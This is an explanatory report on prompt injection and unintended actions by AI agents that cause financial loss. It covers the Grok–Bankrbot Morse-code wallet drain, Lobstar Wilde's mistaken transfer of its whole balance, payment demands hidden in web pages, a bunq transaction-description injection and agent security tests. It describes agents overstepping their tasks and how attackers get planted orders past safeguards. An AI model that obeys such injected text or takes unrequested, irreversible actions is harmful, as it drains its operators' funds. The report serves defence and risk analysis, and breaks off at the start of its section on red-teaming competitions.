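# Prompt injection and unintended agent actions as causes of financial loss in deployed AI systems

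## How an AI agent's mistake or misuse becomes a financial loss

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending payments, and acts on the results. Other software carries out the agent's output, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to read. Companies now connect agents to bank accounts, crypto wallets, customer records and rented computing power, so a wrong choice can cost money before anyone reviews it.

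The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry association, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts: the model, tools, external data sources, memory and a planning procedure.

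*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that handle money, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent only advises. At level 1 it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide on exceptions. At level 2 it transacts within a policy, and people review the results periodically. At level 3 people set only the goals and constraints.

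### One task, from request to payment

A hypothetical wholesaler of bicycle parts uses a level 2 agent. The bookkeeper types a request to pay this week's invoices. The software around the model, called the harness, combines that request with the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools in one text. The model responds with a request to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search and adds the emails and invoices to the text. The model then uses the whole text to produce a payee, an account number and an amount in a format that the payment software accepts.

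That output is a tool call, a single action that an agent takes through software it has been given. The harness passes it to the bank with the wholesaler's credential, a secret (such as an API key or access token) that lets its holder use a service. The bank moves the money and sends back a confirmation, which is added to the text, and the model goes on to the next invoice.

The bank checks the credential and the balance but cannot check why the model picked that account number. The invoice, written by someone outside the company, is now in the same text as the bookkeeper's request.

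### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. Developers use tags to mark passages as system instructions, user requests or tool output, and they train the model to obey some passages and treat others only as information. The model follows the tags because it has learned to, and nothing in its architecture enforces them.

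*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a passage's style influenced how a model represented its source more than the tags marking that source did. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. They then tested the classifier on a conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, it estimated the probability that they were reasoning at 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion about the source of text was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

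Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example in a refund chat. In indirect injection, the text is in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. An indirect attacker doesn't need an account or password, only a way to get text into something the agent reads.

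Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and for decades careless websites let visitors type part of a command into a field meant for a name, which the database then executed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), partly accepts the comparison. The NCSC published it in December 2025. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the system to approve it, data becomes an instruction, as it does in SQL injection.

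Prompt injection cannot be fixed the way SQL injection was. Programmers stopped SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry separately so that the database engine cannot interpret the entry as a command. This works because a database handles commands and entries differently. A language model only predicts the next token and has no separate channel for data. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges induces to use them on their behalf. On this view, designers should assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the agent has, and should limit the tools accordingly.

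Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a similar claim into mathematics. Suppose an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the smallest achievable error is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

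where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap, so the error vanishes only if the overlap does. For single words entering the model the overlap is trivial, since "pay" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the later representations, which take in the context and on which decisions actually rest, the proof assumes the overlap. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible, but it remains an assumption.

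Pant and colleagues add that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding the same content, and conclude that no defence inside the model's shared processing can guarantee prevention. They give no attack rate, and their conclusion does not apply to designs in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

Attack rates have fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which have since been superseded. They show no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and, in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Whether 2% is low enough depends on what the agent can do. It may be tolerable for an assistant that drafts letters, but less so for an agent that reads mail from strangers and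 holds a payment credential, because an attacker can easily send more messages and may need only one payment.

### Three causes and four kinds of loss

Even a model immune to prompt injection could lose its owner money through an unintended action, meaning a harmful action that the operator did not want and no attacker caused. The press often calls such an agent "rogue", but the word should not imply intent. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar but harmless case. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to find out why a dialog box had a stray scrollbar, left the room, and came back to find browser windows opening on his machine, which he had not asked for. With wider permissions, the same resourcefulness could do damage. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical case of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables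 security updates because they require a restart.

Model misuse, the remaining cause, occurs when someone uses a deployed model, or access to it, without authorization or for a forbidden purpose. It often begins with a stolen credential, in which case the model may work exactly as its makers intended, but for an unauthorized user. Each cause has a public example: the wallet transfer involving the chatbot Grok and the trading agent Bankr in May 2026, the deleted database at the company PocketOS, and the key stolen from the AI evaluation group METR.

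An AI agent's mistake or misuse can cause financial loss in four ways. The agent may send funds to someone who should not have them. It may take systems down, which leads to lost sales, repair costs and sometimes compensation. It may leak data, which leads to later spending on investigation, customer notices and legal claims. Because those expenses come later, this loss is the hardest of the four to estimate. Finally, the agent may run up computing charges.

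Compute bills are easy to underestimate because each step is cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an agent stuck in a loop rereads 200,000 tokens of context and writes 2,000 at each step, a step costs $1.60 for input and 8 cents for output. At one step every ten seconds, the agent spends about $605 an hour, or $14,500 a day, at list price before any discount for repeated input. A hundred such agents would spend $1.45 million a day.

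The same kind of loss can have different causes. An injection can run up a compute bill, and a mistake can send money to the wrong account. The cases tend to involve a permission that the task did not need. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler pays forty regular suppliers and never more than $5,000 in a day, but its agent's credential can send any sum to any account. A forged invoice with hidden text could lead the agent to pay $60,000 to a stranger. Even without an attacker, the agent could pay suppliers repeatedly if the bank's confirmations arrive late and it treats each payment as failed. A former contractor who kept a copy of the credential could also empty the account without using the agent at all.

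If the bank accepts that credential only for payments to the forty known accounts, and only up to $5,000 a day, the payment to the stranger fails. The repeated payments stop at $5,000 and go to suppliers who can return them. The contractor can only pay the wholesaler's bills. Restricting the credential this way is an example of least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. It does not improve the agent's choices, so an inflated invoice from a real supplier would still go through, up to the limit.

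*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, starts from the same point: restrictions should hold whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective. It also shows why companies find least privilege hard to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's task changes with each request, and someone or something has to translate a loosely worded sentence into exact permissions. Least privilege is also not sufficient, because all eleven attacks on agents that the paper tabulates involved information flowing where it should not have, while six involved excessive privilege.

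In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all of that access and can approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

### What decides the size of the loss

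Permissions set the ceiling. In advice that Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported in August, the NCSC told organisations to count API keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything that a failure could reach. Below that ceiling, speed and time matter. Time to containment is the time from the first harmful action until the harm stops, and for a harm that repeats at a steady rate

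gross loss ≈ the smaller of (rate × time to containment) and (the most that the permissions allow)

If the wholesaler's agent resends a $900 payment every ten seconds, it sends out $5,400 a minute. By the time a bookkeeper notices half an hour later, the wholesaler has lost $162,000, provided the account held that much. The daily limit of $5,000 would have stopped the sixth payment, less than a minute after the first. A hard limit like this stops the action or the spending automatically, whereas with an alert the losses can continue until someone reads it and acts.

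The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. According to Mascellino, the NCSC advised organisations in August to be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The NCSC had earlier gone further, advising organisations not to deploy an agent if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

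For a single large transfer, though, fast containment hardly helps, because the loss is complete after one action. Recovery then depends on whether anyone can reverse that action. A card payment can often be refunded, but a confirmed transfer of crypto tokens usually comes back only if the recipient returns it. An organisation can restore a deleted database if it has a backup the agent could not reach, but it cannot recall leaked data from someone who has read it. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends that organisations grade actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that a person approve the high-impact ones beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some users click through approval requests without reading them, so the approval provides no real oversight.

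Recovery also means that one incident can have two correct loss figures. The gross loss is the value initially lost or consumed, and the net loss is what remains after recovery, refunds and insurance. If $60,000 leaves the wholesaler's account, the bank retrieves $35,000 and an insurer pays $15,000, the gross loss is $60,000 and the wholesaler's net loss is $10,000, while the insurer loses $15,000. Similarly, when a provider cancels a $14,500 compute charge, the customer's net loss is zero, but the provider still bears the cost of running the machines, which the list price does not show.

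## The Grok and Bankr wallet transfer of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot, a trading bot on the social network X, sent a stranger 3 billion DRB crypto tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. The tokens had a market value of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The stranger had got Grok to publish a payment order, which Bankrbot carried out. He had not stolen a password or a private key, the secret number that normally controls a crypto wallet.

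### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankrbot lets people trade by tagging it on X and asking in ordinary language. It can send, exchange or create crypto tokens, using a wallet that Bankr, the company behind it, creates automatically when an account first interacts with the bot. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), a login service ties each wallet to an X account, so anyone who can log in to the account can also manage the wallet on Bankr's website. Grok has an X account and answers people who tag it, so it received a wallet too.

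In early March 2025, a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new crypto token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and created the token. Other users then got Grok to launch 16 more. Part of the fees from trading these tokens went to Grok's wallet, which had collected over half a million dollars by 13 March, when The Block published its report.

The attacker in 2026 seems to have used a weakness that was already present in that episode. At the time, an account could create a crypto token only if its wallet held 5 million of Bankr's own crypto tokens. Grok's wallet held too few, so someone from Bankr's community sent it the rest, and the token was created. Bankr treated a wallet's contents as proof of what its owner was entitled to do, even though a stranger could add to them.

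Bankr's founder, who uses the pseudonym 0xDeployer, soon stopped the bot from responding to Grok. The founder told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds." According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse code* (2026), 0xDeployer later explained that an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded rule to ignore Grok's replies, meant to keep one language model from passing a prompt injection to another. The developers left the rule out when they rewrote the agent.

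### From a public post to a payment

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique digital item on a blockchain that served as a membership card. This was probably the first step of the attack. According to John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, the wallet could make only limited transfers by default. Rivera Campos's *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026) says the membership lifted the standard limits on transfers and exchanges.

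CryptoSlate more cautiously reports that the attacker found the NFT in the wallet and that the membership was only one part of Bankr's permission system. But *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, an analysis by the makers of a tool that scans prompts for missing defences, says Bankr itself described the membership as "gifted". None of these accounts gives the wallet's limit before and after the gift, so it is unclear whether a transfer of this size would have failed without it.

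The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the plain English text in a reply that tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send the crypto tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner, signed the transfer and broadcast it on Base, the blockchain that held the funds. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. His X profile disappeared within minutes, BeInCrypto reports.

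The original message was also deleted and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so it is unclear exactly what the attacker asked Grok to do. Rivera Campos describes a request for a translation, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) reports that the attacker also asked Grok to relay the result to Bankrbot. If the attacker openly asked for both, Grok did what a user requested, and the injection took effect only in Bankrbot. If the tag and the order to use it were hidden in the code, the injection worked on Grok as well. Bankr's statement leans towards the second possibility, blaming an exploit that "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr".

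### Sound parts, unsound combination

Each component worked roughly as designed. Grok translates text on request, and an accurate translation of a payment order still reads as a payment order. Bankrbot carries out orders that account holders write in ordinary language. Base processed the transfer because it was correctly signed. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, attributes the loss to the way the AI interpreted user input rather than to a flaw in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

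The fault lay in Bankr's use of the same rule for every wallet, that whoever controls the X account controls the money. This rule works reasonably well for people, who seldom post payment orders they do not mean, but strangers determine much of what Grok posts. The attacker could not log in to Grok's account, but he could choose the words of one reply, and that was enough for Bankrbot to make the transfer.

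Bankrbot checked which account had posted the order, but it could not check whether anyone responsible for that account had decided to spend the money. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* calls this a confused-deputy problem, because Bankr's permissions did not distinguish Grok repeating decoded text from Grok giving an instruction.

Here, instructions and data mixed between two systems run by different companies, rather than inside one model as in the bicycle wholesaler's case. Grok posted the words as a translation, Bankrbot treated them as a command, and nothing in the post showed that a stranger had supplied them. Even a model that never confused instructions with data could have posted that reply, because it can translate an order without obeying it.

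The Morse code was probably the least important part of the attack, though it got most of the headlines. Rivera Campos suggests that it made the input look harmless to Grok's safety layer. The code did not hide the order from Bankrbot, which received it in plain English.

### Which check would have broken the chain

CryptoSlate matches each stage of the attack with a control that could have changed the outcome. Bankr could have reviewed the wallet's new capabilities separately when the NFT arrived. Grok's operators could have checked decoded text before publishing it, or filtered replies that looked like commands to other software. At the last stage, Bankr could have required an approved recipient, a spending limit or a person's confirmation.

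Controls at the last stage, where Bankr makes payments, are the most dependable because Bankr only has to know about its own payments. To protect Bankr's users, xAI would have to recognise commands for every bot on X that might act on Grok's posts, including bots it doesn't know exist.

The easiest check was a rule to ignore Grok, which Bankr had already written. It would have stopped the transfer however the attacker encoded the message, but it covers only one account. Any other chatbot with an X account and a Bankr wallet would present the same problem.

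A limit on the payment itself is more general. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes insuring agents against breaches of promises that software can verify, and uses this transfer as an example. If the software around the agent records the recipient and the amount, a program can compare them with a registered cap or list of approved recipients. The result does not depend on how anyone persuaded the agent. Changing the cap or the list requires registering a different promise, so under this scheme a gifted NFT could not have widened the wallet's permissions unnoticed. Making the comparison after the transfer would settle an insurance claim, but to prevent the loss, Bankr would have had to make it before signing.

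Human confirmation is difficult to apply in this case because it requires a person who looks after the wallet, and according to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered Grok's. If Bankrbot had asked for confirmation in a reply on X, the question would have gone to Grok, and the attacker could have tried to prompt the answer too. A request through another channel might have waited indefinitely, which would have been the right outcome for a wallet with no human user.

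After the transfer, Bankr put a stricter block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners of agent wallets to three optional controls: a list of approved IP addresses for API keys, limits on what each key may do, and a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. BeInCrypto presents these controls as new, whereas CryptoSlate describes them as already available. Only the switch addresses the attacker's route, since his order arrived as a public reply and involved no API key. The switch protects only wallets whose owners know to turn it on. A wallet that Bankr creates automatically for an account with no such owner needs the switch on by default.

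### The value lost and the disputed return

The published loss figures are market values, or the number of crypto tokens multiplied by a quoted price. BeInCrypto gives both roughly $150,000 and $174,000, CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. These figures correspond to prices between about 0.005 and 0.0067 cents per DRB token, and they could differ simply because the price was taken at different times.

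The attacker probably received less than the quoted value. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* puts the 3 billion at about 3% of all DRB, and selling that much quickly pushes the price down. ThreatCluster's *AI Prompt Injection Attack Drains $200K from Grok Wallet* (2026) reports that the price temporarily fell 40% as he exchanged his holding for USDC, a crypto token pegged to the dollar, and later stabilised. The estimates above do not include the losses of anyone else who sold DRB during the fall.

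0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. If the 80% refers to the value at the time of the transfer, the gross loss of $150,000 to $200,000 became a net loss of $30,000 to $40,000. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* cites another outlet that reported a full return, but says it found no confirmation of either figure on the blockchain.

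Some reports described the share that was not returned as an informal bug bounty, the reward a company pays to someone who reports a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a community group, disputed Bankr's framing of the return and called the case outright theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. Rivera Campos gives the same sequence of events.

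The order of events affects estimates of future losses. An attacker who always meant to return most of the money poses a limited risk. But if the Task Force is right, Bankr recovered the money because this attacker was easy to identify, and a more careful one could have kept all of it.

### Reports of other exploits

*Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* also lists an earlier theft from the same wallet, in March 2025, of about $330,000 in three crypto tokens. Its only source for this is a secondary outlet, which attributes the theft to "social engineering" and gives no technical details. The analysis found no statement from Bankr about the event, but says that the theft led Bankr to block Grok in mid-March.

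The Block's report from the time casts doubt on this sequence. It attributes the block to Grok's unplanned creation of crypto tokens and to concern for the wallet's funds, and mentions no theft. In the same report, 0xDeployer predicted that the wallet would soon be worth a million dollars, which would be an odd forecast just after a $330,000 loss. A theft later in March remains possible, but it could not have prompted a block that was already in place. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* also claims that the NFT bypassed this block in 2026, whereas 0xDeployer says that the rewritten agent no longer had it. The founder's account is more credible because it concerns the company's own code and admits a mistake. The $330,000 loss should be treated as unconfirmed.

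In a further incident on 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets, locked down its system and promised to reimburse all lost funds, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System After Hacker Breaches 14 Crypto Wallets* (2026). Bankr's initial announcement gave no cause. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had probably exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot again. If so, the stricter block had still not cut the connection between the two bots two weeks after the first transfer. Yu also identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, although this is not a confirmed loss.

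### Lobstar Wilde: a larger transfer with no attacker

Ten weeks before the Grok transfer, another agent had given away crypto tokens worth more, in that case through an unintended action. Nik Pash, a programmer at OpenAI, built the agent, Lobstar Wilde. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he recounts setting it up with a framework called OpenClaw and giving it an X account, a wallet containing $50,000 and freedom to do as it liked. Strangers created a crypto token in its name, LOBSTAR, and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. When someone on X begged for money, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent it to them and posted a mocking comment.

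On 22 February 2026 Pash found that the agent had not run for over six hours. Its conversation history contained a tool call with a name over the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every request that included the history. Before condensing a long conversation, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to files. It does this only when a conversation nears its length limit, and this one crashed before then.

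Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent reconstructed its routine of buying and giving, but did not learn from them that its wallet already held a large allocation of LOBSTAR, a fact it had never written to a file.

A user then asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only afterwards checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent all of it.

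HodlFM (2026) reports a different explanation from an X user. At that day's price, 52,439 LOBSTAR were worth about 4 SOL, and the agent sent 52.4 million, so it may have put the decimal point three places too far to the right. That would require a coincidence, because a thousand times the intended gift would have to match the entire contents of the wallet. Pash's account explains directly why the agent sent everything, and he had the agent's files and conversations to work from. He at first suspected prompt injection but concluded that it was not the cause.

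The user's story may well have been false, but he had asked for only $320, so it does not explain the size of the loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that a cap or a restriction on recipients could catch such a payment without anyone having to establish intent. The same limit would not suit both wallets. A list of approved recipients would have interfered little with the use of Grok's wallet, but it would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from paying strangers, as it regularly did. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have allowed its usual gifts and blocked this one, provided that separate software calculated the dollar value, because the agent's own calculation had failed.

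Estimates of the value of the crypto tokens Lobstar Wilde gave away run from about $250,000 to $441,000, and Pash's own figure is slightly higher, at roughly $450,000. The estimates cover the same tokens but use different prices, about half a cent each for the lowest and 0.84 cents for $441,000. In a post shortly after the transfer, the agent put the value at a quarter of a million dollars. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* also gives $250,000 for the moment of transfer, and explains $441,000 as the value in the following days, after the price had risen. HodlFM and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* instead give about $441,000 as the value at the time. HodlFM also reports that the price rose from 0.38 to about 1.1 cents, which would make the tokens worth between $199,000 and $577,000, so the choice of moment can easily account for the gap.

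The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got around $40,000. There were too few buyers for anyone to sell the whole holding at once at the quoted price. None of these accounts reports that he returned any of the money. Pash had paid nothing for the original allocation, and the publicity brought in new trading fees. He said the wallet, which he had started with $50,000, held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

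## Prompt injection against payment agents on the web and in tests

The transfer from Grok's wallet showed that planted text can cause a transfer of real money, but it is much harder to establish how often this happens. Security researchers have found web pages with hidden text meant to make agents pay, and others have measured how often agents obey such text in tests. Neither finding confirms a loss, because the web pages show only attempts and the test payments are simulated. Confirming a loss requires a victim or a payment traceable to an agent.

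### Payment demands hidden in web pages

Most injections on the public web have nothing to do with payments. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and then reviewed the matches, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Fewer than half of the matches were genuine, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

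Two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections. Over half were instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. Many others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to obtain secret data, and none of the study's categories covers payments. The search could miss disguised or non-English text, as well as injections that a site shows only to AI agents and hides from an archive's crawler.

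Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It filtered pages by phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model classify the results, and gave the remainder to human reviewers. They mostly found pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. The malicious examples were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google reported no victims. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the starting number may have been very small. The archive leaves out most social media, so this method would have missed the message to Grok.

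Security companies have found web pages with prompts meant to make AI agents pay. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 prompt injection cases found in data from the company's own systems. Four sought a payment: a subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the attackers' aims in the company's data, compared with 28.6% for irrelevant output. Unit 42 graded severity by what the attacker wanted because it had little information about which techniques succeed.

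The security firm Forcepoint searched its telemetry for four trigger phrases. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's report on the results, describes two pages that sought money, one through PayPal and one through a donation link at the card processor Stripe. The PayPal page asked for $5,000 and listed the steps for sending it, from which Sewani concludes that its author meant it for immediate use. These details suggest intent, but they don't show that any agent complied. The PayPal page also appears in Unit 42's report, so adding up the two firms' cases would count it twice.

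*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, an early July report by the security company Zscaler, describes the most elaborate attempt. A website posed as documentation for a Python library and used keywords to rise in search results. Its operator used hidden text and metadata to tell agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. The site accepted cards or about 0.0012 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and issued a fake API key after a crypto payment. Zscaler traced the operator to ten code repositories that linked to similar sites, including the running-shoe shop that Unit 42 had already described.

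The other campaign Zscaler described used a fake site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking crypto holdings. Hidden text on the site contained instructions for models to recommend it as the official one. The text had no instructions for an agent to pay, so any loss would presumably have come later, after a person trusted the recommendation.

### Whether any agent paid

None of these reports confirms a payment by an agent. Zscaler found incoming payments to the crypto wallet used in the licence scam, but they were larger than the licence price, so the operator may have used the address in earlier attacks. Outsiders cannot see card payments through Stripe, and a company could easily overlook a $3 charge for a developer licence in its accounts. Some agents may well have paid without anyone noticing, but there is no basis for estimating how many.

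Even so, the licence scam is publicly recorded as a loss. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses" and classifies the harm as realised. Zscaler's report contains evidence only of an attempt. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database will overstate the number of confirmed losses.

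Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox without real funds. Four of the 26 models tested paid for the licence: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the DeBank test, no model was fooled when it could compare the fake site with the official one. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page available. Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", although the payments were simulated.

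The more ordinary injections rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 that they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. Models followed the injected text in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. It was highest, at 3.9%, when the software had stripped the page to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. It was 0.2% for unprocessed pages, but a quarter of those runs failed, largely because the page was too long for the model, which partly explains the low rate. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

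### A two-cent transfer at bunq

Attackers can also inject instructions into a financial assistant through the bank's own records. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a demonstration by their security firm, Blue41, at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a target account with an injection in the description field. When the account holder asked the assistant about recent transactions, the software retrieved the description and passed it to the model. The assistant then displayed a phishing message, a fake request from the bank to log in again.

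This message could mention the customer's real transactions, and it appeared inside the bank's app, where customers have little reason to expect fraud. The assistant did not move any money itself, so a loss would have required the customer to act on the message and an attacker to use whatever the customer gave away.

The bank's filters for suspicious text caught a crude injection. A more careful one looked like an ordinary transaction description and became harmful only in combination with the customer's question and the assistant's access to the account. Blue41 and bunq discussed withholding transaction descriptions when a question doesn't require them, restricting links in the assistant's answers and monitoring its behaviour. They then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the problem. Blue41 found the flaw in testing and reports no attack on a customer.

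### Tests of agents that handle money

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workflows, including lending, insurance and payments. Each had permission checks, logs and a database that the agent could change. They defined 107 vulnerabilities based on real regulatory violations and attacked each in eight ways, for 856 attack cases. They judged an attack's success by what happened in the simulated business, so it did not count if the agent only talked about breaking a rule.

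The attacks' average success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% against Qwen3-Max. In the payment and settlement workflows, it ranged from 6.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.1% against two Qwen models. These rates don't measure prompt injection alone, because only a quarter of the cases used it. The rest relied on techniques such as role play, impersonating an authority and emotional pressure. Many of the vulnerabilities involve something other than sending money, such as leaking information or evading an audit. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

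A payment system can work correctly and still carry out a manipulated purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user approve and cryptographically sign three mandates, which are documents covering the purpose of the purchase, the contents of the cart and the payment. The signatures prove that the user approved the mandates and that nobody altered them afterwards, but they don't show how the agent came to suggest a particular product.

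Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this gap with a shopping agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, and in the attack condition they hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the injection. In six of the ten, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. Every mandate remained valid. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

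The ranking attack would cost a shopper less than a theft would. The shopper still approves the cart and receives a product, so the loss is at most the product's price and often only the difference in value between it and a better choice. An inattentive shopper, however, might approve whatever is ranked first. The study used synthetic data, and Mao and colleagues report that the protocol had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026, so few real purchases can have been exposed by then.

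In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) let more recent models operate a crypto wallet on a test blockchain. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each carried out ten tasks. Six of the tasks contained an injection in material such as an invoice, a governance post or the output of a pricing tool. Opus resisted five of the six. Haiku resisted three and reported trying to follow two others: an offer of free crypto tokens that would have drained the wallet and a request to transfer ownership of a vault. A safety filter in the software around the model blocked those two tool calls.

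Both models proposed the remaining transaction, a deposit to a fake bridge that the documentation they read had recommended. A bridge is a service that moves crypto tokens from one blockchain to another. A deposit to a fake bridge looks the same as a deposit to a real one, so it gives a model that is good at spotting suspicious instructions little to notice, unlike an invoice with an unfamiliar payee. Ghosh gave five scripted versions of this deposit to another instance of Opus 5.5 for review, and it approved all of them.

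Ghosh's guard program refused the deposit because money would leave the wallet and nothing of equal value would come back. It would refuse a genuine bridge for the same reason, unless the owner had approved that bridge in advance. The episodes are too few to give a reliable rate. Ghosh had also told the agents, truthfully, that they were working on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful than they would be in deployment.

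### What skilled attackers achieved in competition

In red-teaming competitions, participants attack a system to find its weaknesses and have time to adapt to its defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition organised by Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which involved calling tools, writing code and operating a computer. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan in March, explains that participants aimed both to hijack the agent and to keep the user from noticing.

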